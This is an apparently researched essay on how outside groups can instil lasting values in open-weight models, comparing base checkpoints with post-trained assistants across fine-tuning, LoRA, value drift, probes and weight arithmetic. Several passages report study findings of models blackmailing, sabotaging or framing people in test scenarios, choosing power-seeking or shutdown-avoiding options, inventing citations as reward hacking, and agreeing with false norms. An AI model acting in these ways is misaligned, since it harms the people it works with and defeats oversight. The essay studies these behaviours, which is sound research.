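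Some developers avoid the problem by publishing more than one version. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling in both 16-bit and 4-bit form. According to Hugging Face, the 16-bit version needs 2 terabytes of GPU memory to run, and the 4-bit version needs 600 gigabytes. A group that can afford the hardware can fine-tune the 16-bit version without converting it.

### Damage to reasoning

Fine-tuning a finished reasoning model can make it worse even at the task it is being trained on. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on 80,000 programming solutions generated by gpt-oss-120b, a larger model that is stronger at programming. Qwen3-8B's scores on two programming tests fell, from 55.1 percent to 41.3 on LiveCodeBench and from 18.8 to 8.7 on OJBench. Its score on one year's competition mathematics stayed about the same, but its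 score on graduate-level science fell by more than 4 points.

The researchers attribute the damage mainly to style. Qwen3-8B has its own habitual phrases for connecting one reasoning step to the next, and imitating gpt-oss-120b's phrases interfered with learning that model's solutions. They tested this by having gpt-oss-120b write the steps of each solution while Qwen3-8B wrote the connecting phrases and the final answer. Training on these mixed texts raised the LiveCodeBench score to 62.9 and the OJBench score to 25.4. Huang and colleagues consider new phrasing generally harmless when training starts from a base model.

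The training was heavy, with up to nine passes through the data, and the community would probably use less. But the community's scholars write differently from Qwen or gpt-oss. If training on their responses disrupted how the model reasons, the assistant could get worse at tasks unrelated to religion, such as marking a mathematics test. The community could reduce this risk by having the model restate the scholars' judgments in its own words and having the scholars check the result.

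LoRA can also preserve a model's reasoning ability, at least when the change is simple. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests. Training every weight made the models safer but worse at mathematics, science and programming. LoRA made them about as safe and preserved most of their reasoning ability, even at rank 1. For the 3,072 × 3,072 matrix mentioned earlier, rank 1 means training only 6,144 numbers.

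The paper explains this with a simplified mathematical model, in which the loss of an old ability follows roughly

$$\text{loss} \propto \frac{\text{rank beyond what the new task needs}}{\text{dimension of the old ability}}$$

LoRA should therefore work best when the new behavior is simple and the existing ability it must preserve is complex. Refusing harmful requests is simple enough that a small change to the weights can produce it. Answering questions about family, money, education and politics from a body of religious texts is much more varied, so the community would probably need a higher LoRA rank, and the results for refusals may not apply to its case.

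### When this route is enough

Most groups that customize a model want to keep the abilities the developer trained into it and need to change only a few values. A tax office might want a different tone and stricter rules about personal advice, but would have no reason to teach a model arithmetic again. Such a group doesn't need the freedom a base checkpoint offers, and starting from one can produce a less capable model. The smallest Hermes 4 model, for example, scored lower in programming than Alibaba's own assistant, which was built from the same base. Fine-tuning that assistant instead would have started from the higher score.

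Thinking Machines Lab has built its business on demand for models that customers can modify. Axios describes its model Inkling as a bet that companies care less about having the smartest general-purpose model than about having one they can customize. In a passage Willison quotes, the company promotes Inkling's efficient reasoning and its ability to handle images and sound as reasons to customize it. Both are much harder for a customer to add than a few new rules. Some people who modify post-trained models only want fewer refusals, and their changes remove some of the developer's judgments without adding others.

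The religious community has a harder problem because it cannot list everything it wants to change. Perplexity could list about 300 topics and test them. The community's differences with the developer would affect a lesson on the history of marriage, the summary of a novel and a reply to someone whose father has just died. On subjects the community's examples do not cover, the model will tend to answer as the developer taught it. The community cannot search the post-training data for those answers in advance, because developers of open-weight reasoning models rarely publish it.

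Training a model on the right norms may also make it more likely to abandon them when a prompt contradicts them. *The Culture Within* (2026) fine-tuned Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on the norms of 67 countries. When the prompt named only the country, the models' agreement with its norms rose by 4.5 to 11.8 points. But when the prompt stated a norm that contradicted the country's real one, the models held to the real one only 4 to 15 percent of the time, less often than before fine-tuning. If a pupil wrongly told the community's assistant that the tradition permits lending at interest, the assistant might agree.

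Fine-tuning could hide disagreements within the tradition as well. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) found that models trained on a population's values matched the population better on average, but their answers became concentrated on one or two dominant views. An assistant trained this way might present the majority ruling on divorce and leave out a respected minority one. Neither study establishes that a base would do better. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) argues that some values do not respond to partial fine-tuning and require new pretraining. If so, a published base would not help with those values, since its pretraining is already complete.

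The community could respond to each failure by adding examples, but its dataset would have to cover more and more of what the assistant does. At 5 billion tokens, the SFT run would cost as much as one starting from a base model. The community would still save on general post-training, but it would be more likely to damage the reasoning it had chosen these weights for.

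## How deep new values go from each starting point

A retrained model can give the religious community's answer to every question in its training data and the developer's answer to the next one. Researchers can measure the depth of the new values by asking four questions about the model:

- Unfamiliar situations: does it act on the new values in situations that its training data did not cover?
- Further training: do the new values survive if someone trains the model again?
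- Range of outputs: do the values hold across everything the model writes, and can it still write as wide a variety of things as before?
- Internal representations: did training change how the model represents a question internally, or only how it answers?

No one appears to have trained a base checkpoint and its post-trained version on the same value data and then examined all four questions. Arora and colleagues trained both versions on the same data and found that the base models changed more, but they measured only how often a value appeared in essays. Most of the other evidence comes from experiments on one starting point at a time.

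### Unfamiliar situations

Examples of good behavior do not always make a model behave well in a new setting. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this on Anthropic's Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*. In the test scenarios, the model works with software tools and can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22 percent of the time.

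The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, which lowered the rate only to 15 percent. Responses that also explained the ethical reasons for the choice lowered it to about 3 percent, and a larger dataset of 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1 percent. The team then tried conversations in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as the 85 million tokens of scenarios, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behavior.

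Three million tokens is less text than the 10,000 responses the community's scholars might write. But the quality of the responses mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should act. Without this step, the rate was 19 percent.

The advice training seems to have started from the finished Claude Sonnet 4, so new behavior can carry over to unfamiliar situations even when training doesn't start from a base checkpoint. But Anthropic was strengthening values it had already trained into the model, while the community would sometimes be training against the developer's values.

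Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so its good behavior partly depended on playing a particular character. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that where safety training has gaps, the model falls back on the portrayals of AIs in its pretraining text, which include a lot of science fiction. A community that gives its assistant a name and a role should therefore test it both with and without them.

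Ordinary post-training can also change behavior in situations that the training data probably never covered. In the *Coopshift* experiments, copies of the same checkpoint played one another for 200 rounds in games that mostly set a player's own gain against the group's. Models cooperated less when they could see the last 40 rounds than when they could see only the last two. The drop averaged about 1 percentage point for base checkpoints, 8 points after SFT and 11 points after preference training or RL.

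A group that starts from finished weights inherits side effects like this one, but starting from a base may create similar ones, since most of the change had appeared by the end of SFT. The base models also may not have been better at cooperating. In a game about contributing to a shared pool, they contributed 57 to 60 percent of the time whatever the payoffs, which could mean they were choosing almost at random.

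### Further training

The community will probably train its assistant again, for example to teach it a new school curriculum, and others may fine-tune the weights if the community publishes them. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that further training tends to pull a model back toward its pretraining behavior. They call this tendency elasticity and compare it to a spring.

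Their theory treats a language model as a program that compresses all its training data at once. If a small amount of new data disturbs the model, its fit to each earlier dataset $\mathcal{D}_i$ worsens in inverse proportion to the size of that dataset:

$$|\mathcal{D}_i| \cdot \Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathcal{P}_\theta \,\|\, \mathcal{P}_{\mathcal{D}_i}) \approx \text{constant}$$

The second factor is how much further the model's distribution has moved from that dataset's distribution. Olmo 3's pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and the community's dataset in the earlier example had 50 million. If the formula held exactly, the same disturbance would move the model about 118,000 times further from the community's data than from the pretraining text.

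The experiments support the direction of this effect but not its size. In one, researchers split an SFT dataset into three parts and saved a copy of the model after training on each. They then trained earlier copies on the outputs of later ones, and vice versa. Training loss was lower when later copies were trained on earlier copies' outputs in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets. Some gaps were clear (0.159 against 0.202) and others were tiny (0.2320 against 0.2327). Loss also depends on how predictable the target text is, so it is only a rough measure of how easily a model reverts.

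In another experiment, the team trained two small base models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe responses and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe responses were safer at first, but they deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. The initial decline was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. If the same holds for other values, the community could not protect its assistant just by adding more examples of the same kind.

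All these models started as base checkpoints, so the results do not show which starting point is better. The pull of pretraining affects both. A finished assistant has also learned from the developer's post-training data, which is usually much larger than anything the community could write, so by the same logic it might also drift back toward the developer's values. Starting from the base would remove that second pull. Ji and colleagues did not test this extension of the theory.

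The choice of later training data also affects how much a model reverts. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on the elasticity theory and argues that the examples causing the most reversion are those whose target responses differ most from what the aligned model would have written. A community updating its assistant could look for such examples and leave them out.

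### The order of the training stages

New values also have to last through the later stages of a group's own post-training. *Value Drifts* traced this in four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. At regular points during training, the researchers asked each model 550 questions on 11 contested topics, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

SFT changed the models' stances early in training. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on real conversations with an earlier chatbot, its share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 points. That share was close to its peak within the first 9 percent of the training steps. Preference optimization then changed the models' stances little on two popular datasets, in which the better and worse responses differed mainly in style and took much the same stance.

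The researchers then built a preference dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one response that supported a position and one that opposed it. This time the result depended on the training method. When training favored supportive answers about immigration, the shift toward support was 0.53 with DPO, 0.15 with SimPO (a variant that needs no reference model) and 0 with PPO, the classic form of RL, which penalizes any drift from the starting model. When training favored opposition, which the model had rarely expressed after SFT, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition.

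This gives the community a reason to prefer a base checkpoint. If it applies DPO directly to a finished assistant, it may be starting from a model that rarely gives the answers the community cares about most. With a base checkpoint, it can first use its own SFT to make those answers common. It could also run SFT on the finished assistant before DPO, but *Value Drifts* did not test how well that works.

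Preference optimization can still change a model's values after SFT, and in the Apertus project it clearly raised agreement with the charter. The two projects measured different things, though, and a model can come to agree more with a broad charter without changing its stance on immigration. The safest course is for the community to measure the model's values after every training stage.

### Range of outputs

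Post-training tends to make a model's outputs more alike. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 bases with four post-trained versions of each. Asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the bases spread their answers fairly evenly, while the post-trained versions strongly favored 7. In lists of ten such numbers, the bases most often included three repeats, as a random process does, but the post-trained versions most often included none.

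The researchers also had the models play two games against a program that could see their probabilities and always countered their most likely move. A predictable player loses such games. The table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost for the 70-billion-parameter models.

| Version | Rock paper scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0.0 | 71.4 |
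| Llama 3.1 base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT and DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3, finished | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's Instruct version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

In hide-and-seek, SFT alone accounts for about half of the drop in performance from the base model to the finished Tülu 3. In a small contest, human judges found the base models' poems the most original, though post-trained models wrote more pleasant ones.

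A model whose answers vary widely has not necessarily learned a community's values deeply, and some of its answers may stray from them. An assistant asked for a ruling on divorce, for example, should not choose one at random. But variety is useful where a tradition accepts several views, or where a teacher wants ten different stories about honesty. West and Potts did not test moral questions, so it is unclear how closely a model's preference for the number 7 relates to a narrow range of opinions.

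Post-training does not have to narrow a model this much. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) presents a method designed to preserve the spread of a model's outputs and its ability to adapt to examples in the prompt. Ordinary instruction-tuned models adapted poorly, but on free-text tasks, models trained with the new method matched their bases in 28 of 33 comparisons, did better in four and worse in one. The instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models were also worse calibrated than their bases in all ten cases, meaning that their probabilities matched actual frequencies less well. The new method gave the best calibration of the three versions in 9 of 15 cases.

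A group with a base checkpoint could use such a method from the start while adding its values. A group with finished weights would first have to recover variety that the developer's training had removed, and these results do not show whether it could. Neither study measured whether a particular set of values holds across a model's full range of outputs.

### Internal representations

If training changes only a model's answers, its old judgments may still be present inside it. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models, each with 4 to 12 billion parameters, to their post-trained versions. It examined how much post-training changes what a model represents and how much it changes the way the model turns those representations into answers.

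In the main task, the models judged whether a German text came from a person or an AI. Laubrock also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to make the same judgment. The probes separated the two kinds of text well. The models' own answers did not, and they often ranked the texts the wrong way round. The study measured sensitivity as

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\mathrm{AUC})$$

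where AUC is the chance that the model rates a random AI text as more AI-like than a random human one, and $z$ converts this chance to a position on the standard normal curve. Guessing gives 0, and a reversed ranking gives a negative number. Post-training lowered the sensitivity of the answers by 0.34 on average. This is about the same as going from picking the AI text out of a pair 50 percent of the time to picking it 40 percent of the time.

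On another task, post-training had the opposite effect. The models had to say whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered poorly until post-training corrected them.

Using the stage checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5, Laubrock found that the change appeared during SFT in both models. Combining the lower layers of one checkpoint with the upper layers of another showed that the altered weights for the authorship task were in the early layers. Laubrock also copied internal states from one checkpoint to the other at chosen points in the prompt. From the middle of the network onward, copying the states at the question that followed the text transferred the change. Copying the states at the text itself did not, so SFT had mostly changed how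 the models used what they had read.

New values might work the same way. The community's assistant could give the community's answer about lending at interest while still representing the question as it did before. An unusual prompt or later training could then bring the old answer back. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* found something similar in character fine-tuning. However, questions of authorship and truth have right answers, unlike many value questions, and Laubrock compared the developers' own checkpoints, not models that outsiders had retrained from different starting points.

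In the same study, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 7B base on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labeled authorship judgments of news texts. The added examples improved the model's answers about newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed its ranking of chat messages. A small dataset can therefore improve a model's answers on some kinds of text and make them worse on another. If the community trained its assistant only on formal questions to a scholar, it would need to check separately how the assistant responds to a teenager's casual message.

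### Values taught before post-training

A group with a base checkpoint can also teach values before it turns the model into an assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens and midtrained them on another 50 billion. In one version, about 1 percent of the text was synthetic news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction and other documents in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well.

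The researchers tested the models on scenarios with two options, one of which served goals such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The ordinary base model chose that option 45 percent of the time, and the model trained on the documents chose it 9 percent of the time. On 1,503 questions that the researchers had not used to write the documents, the rate fell from 40 percent to 6 percent, so the effect was not limited to the scenarios in the training text.

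The team then gave all its models the same SFT and DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the ordinary model still chose the bad option 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on the documents. The values learned early survived about 4 billion tokens of SFT. The test was fairly gentle, because the safety examples in the post-training data covered other matters, such as toxic requests, and did not oppose the new values.

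Early training does not always carry over so directly. Another version, trained on documents about badly behaved AIs, had a rate of 51 percent as a base model but behaved better than the ordinary model after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to target in post-training.

For outsiders, the most useful result is that the documents also worked late in training. In one version, the researchers left pretraining and midtraining unchanged, then added a stage of 1 billion tokens, half new documents and half repeated midtraining data. After post-training, this model chose the bad option 15.2 percent of the time, close to the 13.2 percent for the model that had seen about ten times as many documents throughout training. In the base models, late documents had a larger effect than documents spread throughout. The elasticity theory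 does not easily explain this, because it pools all the training data and ignores its order, which implies that only the amount of data counts.

The late stage lowered the average score on seven ability tests from 49 to 47 percent, and MMLU fell from 53 to 47. The study is also limited because the models were small, the researchers trained each version only once, and they did not try RL.

Kutasov and colleagues used a similar method on the base models behind Claude. They trained the models on synthetic documents about Anthropic's constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs, followed by SFT on a small, general set of conversations. With a large enough set of documents and stories, the rate of blackmail in the test scenario fell from 65 percent to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. Plain documents also taught the models the contents of the constitution better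 than the same material rewritten as conversations.

The researchers then ran RL on a smaller Claude model, and the version trained on the documents kept its advantage. However, the RL tasks rewarded harmless behavior, so they reinforced the same values as the documents. It remains unclear how well the values would hold up under RL that rewarded something else, such as finishing a task by any means.

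Whether an outsider needs a base checkpoint to copy these methods depends on the stage at which each one intervenes:

| Method | Stage | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Documents about well-behaved AIs, spread throughout | Pretraining and midtraining | The means to pretrain a model from scratch |
| The same documents, late | Midtraining | A checkpoint from before midtraining |
| The same documents, at the end | Extra stage after midtraining | A base checkpoint |
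| Constitution documents and stories | Between the base checkpoint and SFT | A base checkpoint |
| Conversations giving ethical advice | SFT | Post-trained weights are enough |

A small group could run the extra stage. By the compute formula given earlier, training a model of this size on 1 billion tokens would take about 29 GPU-hours. Claude's weights are not public, so an outsider can't repeat Anthropic's experiments exactly, but could follow the same steps with an open base model.

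It may also be possible to train a finished assistant on such documents and then repair its conversational behavior with more SFT. Neither paper reports trying this, so the evidence covers only base checkpoints. Both papers also concern how an AI should act, such as not deceiving people and not resisting shutdown. The community could write commentaries, sermons and stories in which an assistant reasons from its texts, but nobody has shown that this would change a model's views on marriage or money to the same degree.

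### A direct comparison on code

The most direct comparison of the two starting points comes from programming. In *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, Sivapiran and Uddin (2026) trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of five models, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on preferred and rejected pieces of code. They used SFT followed by either DPO or BoNBoN, a method that teaches a model to imitate the best of several responses. They built separate datasets for correctness and for code quality, including readability and style.

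According to the paper, the "catastrophic failure" rate was 20 percent for instruction-tuned models and 0 percent for base models. With five models, 20 percent is one model, evidently CodeLlama. The quality score of its instruction-tuned version fell from 0.60 out of 10 to 0.44 with DPO and 0.37 with BoNBoN.

The figure of 0 percent is also doubtful. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the CodeLlama base fell from 3.0 percent to 1.8 percent with DPO, or from about five solved problems to three. Elsewhere, the paper calls the same 40 percent drop a catastrophic failure. The table gives the HumanEval percentages with DPO for all five models.

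| Model | Base, before and after | Instruction-tuned, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 72.0 → 73.8 | 85.4 → 85.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.2 → 53.0 | 61.0 → 56.1 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 3.0 → 1.8 | 39.0 → 37.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 33.5 → 34.1 | 66.5 → 66.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 46.3 → 43.9 | 72.0 → 73.2 |

These results show that a base model has more room to improve, but not that it is safer to train, because two models got worse from each starting point. Across the tests of correct code, base models gained 28.8 percent on average relative to their starting scores, and instruction-tuned models gained 4.9 percent. But every base model in the table finished below the instruction-tuned version with no further training. Sivapiran and Uddin also found that the choice of model predicted success better than the starting point did.

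These results may not apply to values, for two reasons. Running a program shows whether it works, so the researchers could build their pairs for correct code from passing and failing attempts, but value questions have no such test. The base models also had to learn to respond to instructions at all. The Llama 3 base scored 0.03 out of 10 for code quality before training, and the instruction-tuned version scored 5.42.

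More importantly, the developers had already trained the instruction-tuned models to write good code, so the new training pushed them further in the same direction, where they had little left to gain. A community whose values differ from the developer's would be pushing the other way and would have more to change. The model might be harder to change, or might lose more of its other abilities. The study also measured the models only once, right after training, so it doesn't show whether the improvements last.

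### The missing experiment

An experiment with Olmo 3 could compare the starting points properly, because the Allen Institute for AI published the base, the stage checkpoints and the training data. Researchers would write one set of value data and use it to train three models:

- Model A starts from the base. Its SFT data combines the value data with the institute's general examples, after the researchers have removed the institute's answers on moral, political and personal subjects.
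- Model B also starts from the base and uses the same data, but with those answers left in.
- Model C starts from the finished assistant and trains on the value data alone.

Each model would need a control with the same training except for the value data. The experiment includes Model B because A and C differ in two ways. A is never trained on the developer's opinions, and it learns its values at the same time as its general skills. The researchers should also repeat the experiment with a second set of values that contradicts the first. Otherwise, one starting point might look better just because it already favored the values being taught.

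The three models should reach the same level of agreement on the trained subjects, perhaps 80 percent, before any further tests. Ji and colleagues found that more heavily trained models deteriorate faster, so comparing models at different levels would be misleading.

To test the models in unfamiliar situations, community members would grade answers on subjects missing from the value data, without knowing which model wrote them. Some tasks should involve actions, such as using a search tool to choose books for a school library. The researchers should also repeat some questions with the assistant under a different name.

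For further training, each model would go through two more rounds of SFT in separate copies, one on ordinary mathematics and programming and one on 100 to 2,000 examples that oppose the new values. The share of the change that survives is

$$R = \frac{A_2 - A_0}{A_1 - A_0}$$

where $A_0$ is the control's agreement with the values, $A_1$ is the model's agreement after value training and $A_2$ is its agreement after the extra round. If agreement goes from 40 percent to 80 and then back to 70, three quarters of the change has survived.

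To test range, the researchers would draw many responses to each prompt and ask for letters, stories, lesson plans and short replies. They would measure how many responses fit the values, how much the responses vary, and how often accepted minority views appear. They could also train probes to predict each control's original answer and check whether the retrained model still represents it internally. Copying internal states between the control and the retrained model would then test whether the old answer can still affect what the model writes.

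Several runs of each model, in at least two sizes, would show whether the differences are larger than chance would produce. If A kept its values better than B and C, the developer's opinions would be the obstacle, and a published base would help groups avoid them. If A and B did equally well and both beat C, the advantage would come from teaching values and general skills together. If all three performed alike, a group that wanted lasting values would have little reason to give up the abilities of a finished assistant.

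## Using both checkpoints together, and approximating a base that was withheld

A group with both checkpoints can subtract the base weights from the post-trained weights to isolate the changes from the developer's post-training. It can also train the base and add the resulting weight changes to the post-trained model, or ask both models the same questions and compare their answers. A group with only the post-trained weights cannot do any of this exactly, but it may be able to build a rough substitute for the missing base.

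### The weight difference

Post-training normally leaves a model's layout alone, so each number in the base has a counterpart in the post-trained weights. The weight difference is

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{post}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

and it contains the combined effect of the developer's SFT, preference optimization and RL. Computing it takes no training and no data.

The difference is usually small. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-FT*, measured it with the ratio

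$$\sigma = \frac{\sum |W_{\text{base}} - W_{\text{post}}|}{\sum |W_{\text{base}}| + \sum |W_{\text{post}}|}$$

and found 0.016 for Llama 3.1 8B and less than 0.03 for the other pairs they examined. The denominator counts the weights of both models, so 0.016 means that post-training moved the weights by about 3 percent of their average size.

Small changes to a model have roughly additive effects. If one kind of training changes the weights by $\delta_1$ and another by $\delta_2$, then for any output $f$ of the model

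$$f(\theta + \delta_1 + \delta_2) \approx f(\theta) + \nabla f \cdot \delta_1 + \nabla f \cdot \delta_2$$

The approximation leaves out interactions between the two changes. These interactions grow when the changes are large or when both affect the same behavior.

Researchers began to use this in 2022 under the name task arithmetic. They found that adding a fine-tuning difference to a model could teach it a task, subtracting the difference could make it forget one, and several differences could be added together. Huang, Li and colleagues applied the idea to assistants in *Chat Vector* (2023). They pretrained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 base further on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, then added the difference between Meta's chat model and the original base.

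The resulting model followed instructions in Chinese, although it had not been trained on Chinese conversations. GPT-4 gave its answers to 80 questions an average score of 7.03 out of 10. A version instead fine-tuned on about 80,000 Chinese prompts and responses scored 6.13, and a version with both the fine-tuning and the added difference scored 7.37. The added difference also lowered the average toxicity of the model's Chinese text from 0.16 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

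Huang and colleagues report that the model also declined inappropriate requests in Chinese, so the difference carried some of Meta's refusals into a new language along with the ability to hold a conversation. If the religious community pretrained a base on its own texts and then added the developer's difference, it would get a working assistant very cheaply, but probably with the developer's judgments too.

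A weight difference can also be transferred between versions of a model. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues added the fine-tuning difference from Llama 3.0 8B to the Llama 3.1 8B base. This raised accuracy on IFEval, an instruction-following test, by 46.9 percent, and the resulting model surpassed Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct. A community could try to transfer its own training to a newer model in the same way, but only if the developer publishes the newer base.

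It is also possible to add only part of the difference:

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\tau, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1$$

İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, found that weakening the instruction tuning made models better at learning a task from examples in the prompt but somewhat worse at following instructions. Weighted mixing also helped a Tajik chatbot built on Google's Gemma 3 recover general abilities that its Tajik training had weakened. The best version, described in *Soro* (2026), combined the Tajik-trained weights and Google's instruction-tuned weights in a mix of about 80 percent to 20 percent.

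### Training the base and updating the assistant

Wu and colleagues proposed training the base and then applying the change to the post-trained model:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{post}} + (\theta_{\text{tuned base}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Suppose one parameter is 1.0 in the base and 1.3 in the post-trained model, and fine-tuning the base lowers it to 0.9. Shadow-FT adds that change to the post-trained model, which gives 1.3 + (0.9 − 1.0) = 1.2. Chat Vector instead adds the difference between the post-trained model and the original base to the fine-tuned base, which gives the same result, 0.9 + (1.3 − 1.0) = 1.2. In practice, the methods differ in how much training the base receives, which was billions of tokens for Chat Vector and 2,000 examples in the main Shadow-FT experiments.

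The detour is meant to avoid the damage that direct fine-tuning can do to a finished assistant. *How2Everything* (2026) reports such damage in models fine-tuned to write step-by-step instructions. The same SFT data raised the score of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base from 24.9 to 26.1 but lowered the Instruct version's score from 30.2 to 22.1. With Qwen3-8B, the base lost 0.3 points and the post-trained version lost 2.9. The tuned Olmo base still scored below the untouched Instruct model, so a group that wants the best assistant can't just use the tuned base.

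Wu and colleagues looked for the cause in training. When they trained Qwen3-8B directly, its initial loss was 22.6 percent higher than the base's. Its gradient, which determines the direction and size of each update, was 3.25 times as large. The gradient then shrank quickly, and the final loss was still 2.4 percent higher than the base's. They take this as a sign that earlier post-training resists new training, much as the elasticity theory would predict.

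In *GIFT*, Ruan, Du and colleagues (2026) independently tested the same formula using 2,000 mathematics examples. The table shows average scores from both studies. Wu and colleagues averaged 19 tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge, while Ruan and colleagues averaged five mathematics tests, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Model | Study | Untouched | Trained directly | Trained through the base |
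|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Wu and colleagues | 68.0 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | Wu and colleagues | 74.6 | 73.4 | 75.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Wu and colleagues | 74.5 | 74.8 | 75.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Wu and colleagues | 54.8 | 56.0 | 56.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ruan and colleagues | 16.8 | 8.9 | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | Ruan and colleagues | 16.8 | 12.2 | 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ruan and colleagues | 41.3 | 21.2 | 38.0 |

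Training through the base gave a higher average score than direct training in every row. Its gains over the untouched model were small, at most 1.4 points, so the main benefit is that the assistant loses less of what it could already do. But when Wu and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, direct training gave the better programming score, 53.4 against 51.8, and both methods lowered the knowledge score of the smallest Llama model.

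The formula also works with preference optimization. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 54.8 before training. After DPO on 1,000 pairs of mathematical solutions, it averaged 55.4 when the training went through the base and 54.6 when it didn't. The differences are small, and the pairs concerned correct steps in mathematics, not moral or political preferences.

### When the addition fails

Qwen2.5 7B is the only model in the table that performed worse after training through the base than with no training. Ruan and colleagues point out that its developer had already optimized it heavily, which leaves little room for improvement and more that further training can disrupt. In a second experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 medical questions. The transferred training raised the score on one medical test from 55.2 to 65.6. But on unseen questions from the training dataset, the score fell from 57.4 to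 55.9, while direct training raised it slightly.

Their own method, GIFT, avoided both losses. It still trains the base and adds the change to the assistant, but it weights each token of the training text by the probability $q_t$ that the post-trained model gives it:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t q_t \log p_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

On Qwen2.5 7B, this method gave 42.9. It is probably a poor choice for changing values, however, because it gives the least weight to the places where the community disagrees with the developer. If a scholar's ruling forbids something that the developer's assistant would permit, the assistant will give the word "forbidden" a low probability, so the word will have almost no effect on training.

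The basic formula has a related weakness, because it keeps the developer's entire weight difference. In the one-parameter example, the community's training lowered the value to 0.9, but the final value of 1.2 is much closer to the developer's 1.3. A real value judgment depends on a great many weights, so this example can't show what a model would say, but it does show that the formula adds the community's change without removing the developer's. None of these experiments taught a model values that opposed its developer's. The formula looks better suited to adding knowledge or a new manner of speaking than to overturning existing answers.

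Stage checkpoints might offer a way around this. With Olmo 3, a group could compute how the RL stage alone changed the weights and add that change to a model it had trained with its own SFT and preference optimization. The new model would receive some of the developer's reasoning training without its preference stage. But the developer ran RL on top of its own earlier stages, so the change might not work on a different model, and the group would have to test it.

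The subtraction can also go wrong. If the published base is not the assistant's immediate parent, as with K2-Base and Kimi K2.5, the difference also includes further pretraining. A four-bit release, such as gpt-oss or Kimi K3, causes a smaller problem because the rounding errors in its weights would end up in the difference. Two models with different layouts cannot be subtracted.

### What a base adds to an audit

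An auditor who finds an unwanted behavior in an assistant can look for its source by comparing the assistant with its own base, which shares everything up to the point where post-training began. Another company's assistant can't serve this purpose because it differs in pretraining data and size as well as post-training. Without the base, nobody outside the company can tell which behaviors post-training introduced.

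Naboulsi (2026) chose open models for this reason in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, which tested whether post-training makes models invent sources. The study used three model families, built on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and OLMo 2 13B, each with a base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoint. All 12 checkpoints answered 900 questions about American case law, science and medicine. Some questions concerned well-known works, some real but obscure ones, and some had no correct source.

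On the questions about obscure works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8 percent for the bases to 56.7 percent for the final post-trained models. Most of the rise had happened by the end of SFT, and the DPO and final checkpoints had about the same rate. An auditor with only the base and the final model would have found the increase but could not have known that most of it occurred during SFT.

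The wording of the request mattered as well. The table gives the estimated percentage of answers with a fabricated citation, across all the questions.

| Models | Plain question | Question asking for at least two citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0 | 0.8 |
| Post-trained | 34.2 | 73.7 |

Asking for a long answer without mentioning sources raised the post-trained models' rate much less, to about 45 percent, so the request for citations did more than make answers longer.

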